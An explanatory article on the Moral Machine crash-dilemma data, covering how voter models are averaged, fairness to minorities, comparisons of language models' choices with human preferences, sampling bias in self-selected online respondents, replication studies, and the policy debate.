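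In tests on 3,000 dilemmas with two options, the average model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore loses little compared with polling the individual models, but those models may be poor at predicting people's choices. Each voter had made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In a simulation with only ten features, 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this shortage of data and point to Kim and colleagues' method, which uses data from the group to help estimate each person's weights. That method reintroduces the assumptions that Sivill questions.

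They present the car system as a proof of concept. Some of them also worked on a version for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine website, these voters knew the subject and had a stake in the result.

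### How averaging treats a minority

Averaging also has a fairness problem that better data would not fix. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) imagine a population of two groups, each with a single shared list of weights. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, it gets its way in less than a share α of the cases where the groups disagree.

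To see why, picture each list of weights as an arrow. Only its direction matters, because doubling every weight changes no decision. If the angle between the two arrows is φ, the average arrow lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputes. Take a minority of 30%. If the groups disagree in half of all cases (φ = 90°), it wins about 26% of the disputes. If they disagree in five sixths of cases (φ = 150°), it wins only about 13%. The minority loses most when it has most to disagree about.

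Dishonest answers make matters worse, because the majority can exaggerate its position just enough to cancel the minority's influence and bring the average to exactly what the majority wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the answers are stable, meaning that neither group gains by changing its own. Using the median weight for each feature instead of the average lets the majority win every time even when everyone is honest. Applying the views of one randomly chosen person gives the minority its fair share and removes any reason to lie, but it makes life-and-death decisions depend on chance.

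The argument is mathematical and doesn't use Moral Machine answers, so it can't show how much any real group lost in Noothigattu and colleagues' average. The loss for broad demographic groups is probably modest, because all nine preferences point the same way in every demographic group that Awad and colleagues compared. Smaller groups with unusual views could fare much worse. People who thought they were taking a quiz are also unlikely to have answered strategically, but strategic answers would become a concern if a manufacturer announced that it would use the next round of votes to program its cars.

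### Language models take the test

Recently, researchers have most often used the data to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with people. Takemoto (2023) made the first such comparison in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. He described up to 50,000 crashes in text, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2", and calculated the same nine AMCEs as Awad's team. He then compared the results with the worldwide human AMCEs from the Nature paper.

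Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked it why, it often replied, wrongly, that its choice would cause fewer deaths. Its negative score may therefore reflect misreading of the scenarios rather than a moral view, and the same could be true of other odd scores from weak models.

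Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models with the same worldwide baseline. They measured the straight-line distance between each model's nine AMCEs and the human ones. The distances use raw AMCEs, so they can't be compared with the Moral Machine distances between countries. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but newer versions were not reliably closer. For example, the small version of Llama 3 had a distance of 0.8, while its successor, Llama 3.1, had a distance of 1.6.

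Ahmad and Takemoto do not include a coin-flipper, which would be a useful reference point. Random choices give nine AMCEs of zero, so the coin's distance is simply the length of the human list. With the rounded human values that they quote, this comes to about 1.1:

| Respondent | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9 to 1.0 |
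| a coin | about 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 2.0 |

The median open model scored 1.2, so at least half of the open models were no closer to human preferences than random choice would be. A model with such a score could still have consistent preferences that differ from people's. Claude 3 Opus strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, but it also favoured passengers, less fit people and people of lower status, all against the human trend.

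In both studies, the models' preferences often matched people's but were stronger. GPT-4's AMCEs for species and number were above 0.9, against about 0.6 for people. Takemoto suggests that models make more uncompromising decisions than people do. But this compares a single model with an average over many people. An AMCE of 0.6 for species means that 80% of human choices spared the humans, and it could come from a population in which four fifths always save the humans and the rest always save the pets. Each of those people would be as uncompromising as GPT-4. To match their average, a single model would have to save the pets in one crash out of five.

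### Other baselines: languages, personas and nationalities

A worldwide average also hides differences between countries and groups, so later studies use narrower baselines. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 100 languages against human preferences on six of the nine dimensions. They found the models' moral biases depend on the language of the question. Ng and Kasneci used the country scores from the project's online viewer.

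*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) compares language models with groups of respondents in the survey subset. The researchers told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer as, for example, a man, a conservative or someone with a PhD, and used the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) of the matching respondents as the baseline. For Western and Eastern personas, they averaged the AMCEs of countries, weighting each country by its number of responses.

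Political personas changed the models' choices much more than politics divides the human respondents. GPT-4o's AMCEs as a conservative and as a progressive differed by 0.48, by far its largest gap between opposite personas. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status and the progressive one favoured people of lower status, whereas progressives in the survey still leaned towards higher status. GPT-4o's answers seem to reflect a political stereotype that the survey respondents don't fit.

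The distances also vary between studies. In this study, GPT-4o without a persona scored 0.85 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.02, so GPT-4o was closer to people. Ahmad and Takemoto had found the opposite, with GPT-3.5 at 0.7 to 0.9 and GPT-4o at 0.9 to 1.0. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more human-like.

In 2025, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues used the Classic-mode data in *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*. They had small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen answer as people with 852 different combinations of age, gender and nationality, and posed the Switch, Loop and Footbridge dilemmas in the language of each nationality. They compared the answers with the percentage of people in each of six countries who chose to intervene. The largest gap was in Switch, where Qwen intervened 20% of the time when answering as a French person, whereas 90.5% of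 real French respondents did.

Adding Qwen's reported deviations to the human figures shows that it also intervened more often in Loop than in Switch for all six nationalities, whereas Awad and colleagues found the reverse in all 42 countries. The nationality results are harder to interpret because the models were told to adopt "all the typical stereotypes" of the persona, and the language changed along with the nationality. A gap in the French results, for example, could come from the model's stereotype of French people or from its weaker grasp of French.

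The newest models in Ahmad and Takemoto's comparison date from late 2024, and the two 2025 studies used none newer. These models' scores don't predict how the far more capable systems of late 2026 would perform.

### Is agreement with people a moral benchmark?

The philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using moral dilemmas as benchmarks in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). A machine-learning benchmark needs right answers to score against, such as the correct label for a photograph, but moral dilemmas have no agreed answers. Counting votes doesn't supply right answers, because most people could be wrong. Philosophers devised the dilemmas to probe intuitions and test principles, and LaCroix argues that using them to validate a machine's decisions misunderstands their purpose.

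Noothigattu and colleagues, with Awad as a co-author, write that the website's original purpose was to understand how people make moral decisions, and that their own project began when they realised they could also use the data to automate such decisions. LaCroix's objection therefore applies to their voting system, which uses people's preferences as a substitute for agreed principles, but not to the Nature paper, whose aim was descriptive.

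Defenders of the language-model comparisons can reply that these studies measure agreement, not correctness. How closely a model's choices match those of Moral Machine respondents is a factual question, even if the dilemmas themselves have no right answer. The question is worth asking because people may want to know when a system they consult gives unusual answers. But this defense fails when researchers treat closeness to respondents as moral quality, as Ahmad and Takemoto do when they conclude that larger models "generally make better ethical decisions", although they measured only distance from the human average.

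The German government's ethics code for automated driving, which Ahmad and Takemoto discuss, calls for equal treatment regardless of personal characteristics. If a model followed that rule by ignoring age, gender, fitness and status, but matched people exactly on everything else, its distance from the same rounded human values would be about 0.6, equal to GPT-4's best score. A model that copied the respondents perfectly would score 0, but it would break the rule whenever it chose the young over the old.

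## Can a self-selected online sample stand for the public?

The voting system for cars and the comparisons with language models both treat the website's visitors as stand-ins for people in general. But these visitors came across a link and chose to play, so they aren't a random sample of any population. How well their answers represent everyone else's depends on who they were and how the site asked its question.

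### Mostly young, male and college-educated

Awad and colleagues have demographic information only for the users who answered an optional survey, about 586,000 of 2.3 million, or one in four. Of these, 27% were women, 2% gave another answer and the rest were men. Most had gone to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

The surplus of men distorts the results less than one might expect. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the worldwide AMCE for sparing females as 0.12, so 56% of choices spared them. If women spare females 6 percentage points more often than men, which is probably what the team's regression result means, raising women's share of the sample from 28% to 50% would increase the share of choices sparing females by 0.22 × 6, or about 1.3 points. The AMCE would rise from 0.12 to about 0.15.

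The mix of countries could matter more. Americans make up about a fifth of users, so the worldwide averages lean towards American answers. Awad and colleagues consider weighting countries equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as China, or by population, which would let the largest countries dominate. They think each option is defensible but open to criticism, and they keep the mix of visitors that the site attracted. Weighting by population would make China count for far more, and users there have one of the weakest preferences for sparing the young in the data.

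### Reweighting the American answers

For the United States, the team checked whether a more typical mix of people would change the results. It used post-stratification, which gives more weight to answers from groups that are too small in the sample:

1. Sort the American survey takers aged 15 to 75 into cells by age (six bands), gender (two), income (five) and education (five). This makes 300 cells.
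2. Sort 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's 2012–2016 American Community Survey in the same way.
3. Divide each cell's share of the census records by its share of the respondents to get a weight.
4. Estimate the nine effects again with these weights.

For example, if older women on low incomes made up 2% of the census records but 0.1% of respondents, each of their answers would count twenty times. The team left out the 20 cells, out of 300, that had no respondents. These cells cover less than 4% of the people in the census data.

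Most of the nine effects barely moved. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed direction or rank.

The method assumes that volunteers resemble non-volunteers in the same demographic group, which Awad and colleagues call "a strong assumption". A 70-year-old woman who plays a viral game about fatal crashes may not think like other 70-year-old women with the same income and education.

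The stable result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Reweighting can change an average only if the traits used for weighting are related to the answers, and the team had already found that age, gender, income and education make little difference. Weighting by them was therefore unlikely to change much, however unusual the visitors were in other ways. The census data lack religiosity, which had one of the two most notable effects, and any measure of interest in technology or online games. The team also did not reweight answers from the other 129 countries, so the clusters and country correlations rest on unweighted answers.

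### Why 448,125 people may be worth 75

A large sample reduces random error, but it does nothing about a difference between people who take part and people who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed the error of a sample average as the product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and giving a particular answer. The formula is exact for any sample, as long as the recorded answers match what people really think.

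Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. When people select themselves, nothing does. Meng therefore calculates an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate average:

effective size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

He estimated ρ by comparing a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election with the actual result. For Donald Trump's support, ρ was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

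The Moral Machine has 448,125 American respondents out of roughly 240 million adults, so f is about 0.00187. With the same correlation, the effective size is 0.00187 / 0.000025, or about 75. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Assumed correlation | Equally accurate random sample | Error on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1,870 people | 1.2 percentage points |
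| 0.005 | about 75 people | 5.8 percentage points |
| 0.01 | about 19 people | 11.6 percentage points |

A small difference in who takes part is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005. If Americans were evenly split over which of two groups to spare in a crash, and 208 in every 100,000 people on one side visited the site compared with 165 in every 100,000 on the other, the sample would show a split of about 56 to 44. That result would be off by about 6 points, while the usual margin of error for 448,125 people is only about 0.15 points.

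Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies his framework to the 2024 US presidential election, restates it for close races. If f and ρ stay fixed, the error, measured in reported standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. The usual corrections for weighting don't help. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the traditional effective sample size accounts for uneven weights but not for any selection bias that remains after weighting.

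The figure of 75 is still only an illustration, because nobody knows the correlation for the Moral Machine. It can't be calculated from the sample, since everyone in the sample took part, and no election will show the public's true answers to these dilemmas. The borrowed value may also overstate the bias. On an evenly split question, it means that one side was about 10% more likely to respond than the other in Meng's example, but 26% more likely in the Moral Machine, which reached a smaller share of the population. With a 10% gap, the American sample would be as informative as a random sample of about 400 people.

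Errors of this size matter most for the weaker of the nine preferences. An error of 5.8 points in the share of choices changes an AMCE by about 0.12. That is enough to eliminate the worldwide preference for females (0.12), pedestrians (0.10) or inaction (0.06), but it would leave most of the preference for the young (0.49). Selection alone could produce the preference for the young only if people who would spare the young were nearly three times as likely to visit the site as people who would spare the old.

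Meng's formula also concerns averages, and not every use of the data depends on them. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to criticism of a very large Covid-19 survey, argues that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Similarly, the Moral Machine's estimates of each country's preference for the young could all be wrong and still put the countries in the right order, if the error was similar everywhere.

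### Two defences of the sample

Awad and colleagues first defend the sample by comparing countries. The clusters of countries they found broadly match established cultural groups, and countries' preferences correlate with measures such as individualism and economic inequality. The researchers take this as a good sign that the data are reliable.

Differences in who is online might produce these patterns, though random noise would not. Nearly everyone in a rich country has internet access, but in a poorer one the people who play a browser game are likely to be wealthier, more urban and better educated than their neighbours. The site was available in only ten languages, so many visitors from countries such as Turkey or Indonesia had to use a foreign one or rely on the pictures. If players in poorer countries are more forgiving of jaywalkers than their neighbours are, national income would correlate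 with the preference for sparing people who cross legally, even if the publics of rich and poor countries agreed completely.

Self-selection probably can't explain all the differences between countries. The traits in the survey have small effects, so a surplus of wealthy or educated visitors should not change a country's results much. The clusters don't follow internet access either. Most people in both Japan and Germany are online, yet the two countries fall into different clusters, and France is grouped with Latin America. Selection could more easily explain part of the modest correlations with income and, as the team suggests, inequality. No outside study appears to have tested this, although researchers could add the share of people online to the team's regressions or reweight the respondents in several countries.

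Even if the country patterns are real, they are evidence only of how countries differ from one another. If young internet users everywhere care more than older people about sparing the young, the data could overstate that preference in every country without changing how the countries rank.

In their second defence, Awad and colleagues change the population that the sample is supposed to represent. They argue that the sample is close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to use them first. This is plausible for some visitors, but others came from Reddit or YouTube to play a game. The argument also implies that only 28% of early adopters are women, which the team admits is hard to verify. The site's survey included four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence, but the paper doesn't use the answers.

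The defence also fits poorly with the argument in the paper's introduction that driverless cars need acceptance from the wider public as well as from customers. That public includes people who may never buy a driverless car but could be hit by one, such as an 80-year-old pedestrian.

Awad and colleagues add that their sample is less biased than those in much of psychology and behavioural economics. That may be true, but it doesn't make the sample representative.

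### The same dilemmas with new people

A more direct test is to recruit people in another way. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, used a paid research panel to recruit about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. They aimed to match each country's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, though older people were still somewhat underrepresented. They kept 2,352 participants after removing those who failed attention checks.

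About half of these people faced forced choices like those on the website, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. Bigman and Gray asked about eight of the nine preferences, leaving out humans versus pets, and report that the answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results.

The results match more in direction than in strength. In Bigman and Gray's study, 96.1% chose to save children over elderly people, while about 74.5% of choices on the website favored the younger group. For women over men, the figures are 87.7% and 56%. The different questions probably explain much of the gap. A Moral Machine crash combines age or gender with traffic signals, lanes and passengers, any of which can decide the case. Bigman and Gray asked for a general rule about one feature at a time, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer.

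Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted the website's pictures for six online studies in the United States and a laboratory study in Denmark. The 128 Danish participants judged 28 crashes from each of three perspectives (observer, passenger and pedestrian). They tended to save larger groups and groups with a child, and to sacrifice pedestrians who crossed on red. Their average age was 25, so they were not a cross-section of the public. But 65% were women, so the same preferences appeared in a group with a very different gender balance from the website's.

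The American studies also found a preference for saving larger groups, but did not clearly find one for saving children. Replacing one of two adult passengers with a child made no significant difference to whether people sacrificed a lone pedestrian to save the passengers.

Frank and colleagues also found that small changes in the task affected whether people chose to save pedestrians or passengers. In their first American study, participants given five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, while those given thirty seconds did so 36.5% of the time. In Denmark, participants with more time sacrificed pedestrians 58% of the time when they imagined being a passenger and 43% when they imagined being a pedestrian. The preference for pedestrians was also the one that changed when Awad's team reweighted the American answers, so it is among the least secure of the nine preferences.

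### What happens when people can choose equality

Bigman and Gray's main objection concerns the question, not the sample. The website made people choose a victim, so nobody could say that the car should ignore age or gender. They gave the other half of their participants a third option, which was to treat both groups equally. A second study, with 843 Americans, reworded this option to make clear that the car would still decide whom to kill, but without considering the feature in question. Paulo and colleagues report several of the detailed figures:

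| Whom should the car save? | Two options | Chose equality, first wording | Chose equality, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| children or elderly people | 96.1% children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| women or men | 87.7% women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| more people or fewer | 99.6% more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

With the first wording, only 22.2% still wanted to save children over elderly people. Bigman and Gray assigned participants to the two versions at random, so the options offered, rather than who took part, explain the drop from 96.1%. The drop is also far larger than the errors in the illustration of Meng's formula.

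In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the first version of the equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing, which made it more attractive. With the new wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Part of that drop could also be due to the change of sample, because the second study used a convenience sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

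The reply also presents unpublished data from the website. After their thirteen decisions, users could adjust a slider for each of the nine preferences, with the middle meaning no preference. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the answers still leaned clearly towards humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, inaction and pedestrians, the most common position was the middle. Social status was the exception, because users had favoured people of higher status in the crash scenarios but favoured equality on the slider.

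Paulo and colleagues suggest that users may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices. The site made this easy, because each slider started at the site's estimate of the user's preference and not in the middle. Awad and colleagues also looked at only the people who had moved the slider in question and found the same pattern. That check excludes users who left the slider alone, but not those who moved it only slightly. Because the slider settings come from the website's own visitors, they can't show what anyone else would choose.

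The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Under both methods, participants favoured equal treatment on gender, fitness and status, and favoured saving more people. With the second wording, 53.1% of Bigman and Gray's participants also wanted to spare people who obey the law. The two sides disagree mainly about age.

Part of that disagreement may come from the word "equally". Paulo and colleagues note that it could mean ignoring age and following some other rule, such as staying in lane, or choosing at random. People might like the first and reject the second. A car that chose at random between a large and a small group would kill the larger one half the time, and almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's study wanted to save fewer people.

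Offering people other options could change the results again. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produced the best outcome. Moral Machine users never had that choice, because the car's brakes had failed.

### The dispute over policy

The Nature paper advises policymakers to know the public's preferences even if they decide not to follow them. It warns that if the rules give children no special status, policymakers will face a "strong backlash" when a driverless car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

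Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) soon objected in a letter to Nature titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) rejects the project's premise and calls its assumptions about driverless cars, morality and law "breathtakingly reckless". *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) criticises the idea of crowdsourcing rules for cars, and notes that the recorded preferences include sacrificing people who are old, overweight or homeless. Even a perfectly representative sample would not satisfy critics who think popularity is the wrong basis for such rules.

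Awad and colleagues accept part of this, writing that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word" because the sample may not be representative. But their warning about a backlash is a prediction about the general public. Bigman and Gray's results give some reason to doubt that prediction, since most of their participants wanted cars to treat young and old equally. Those participants were answering a hypothetical question, however, and might react differently to news of a real child's death.
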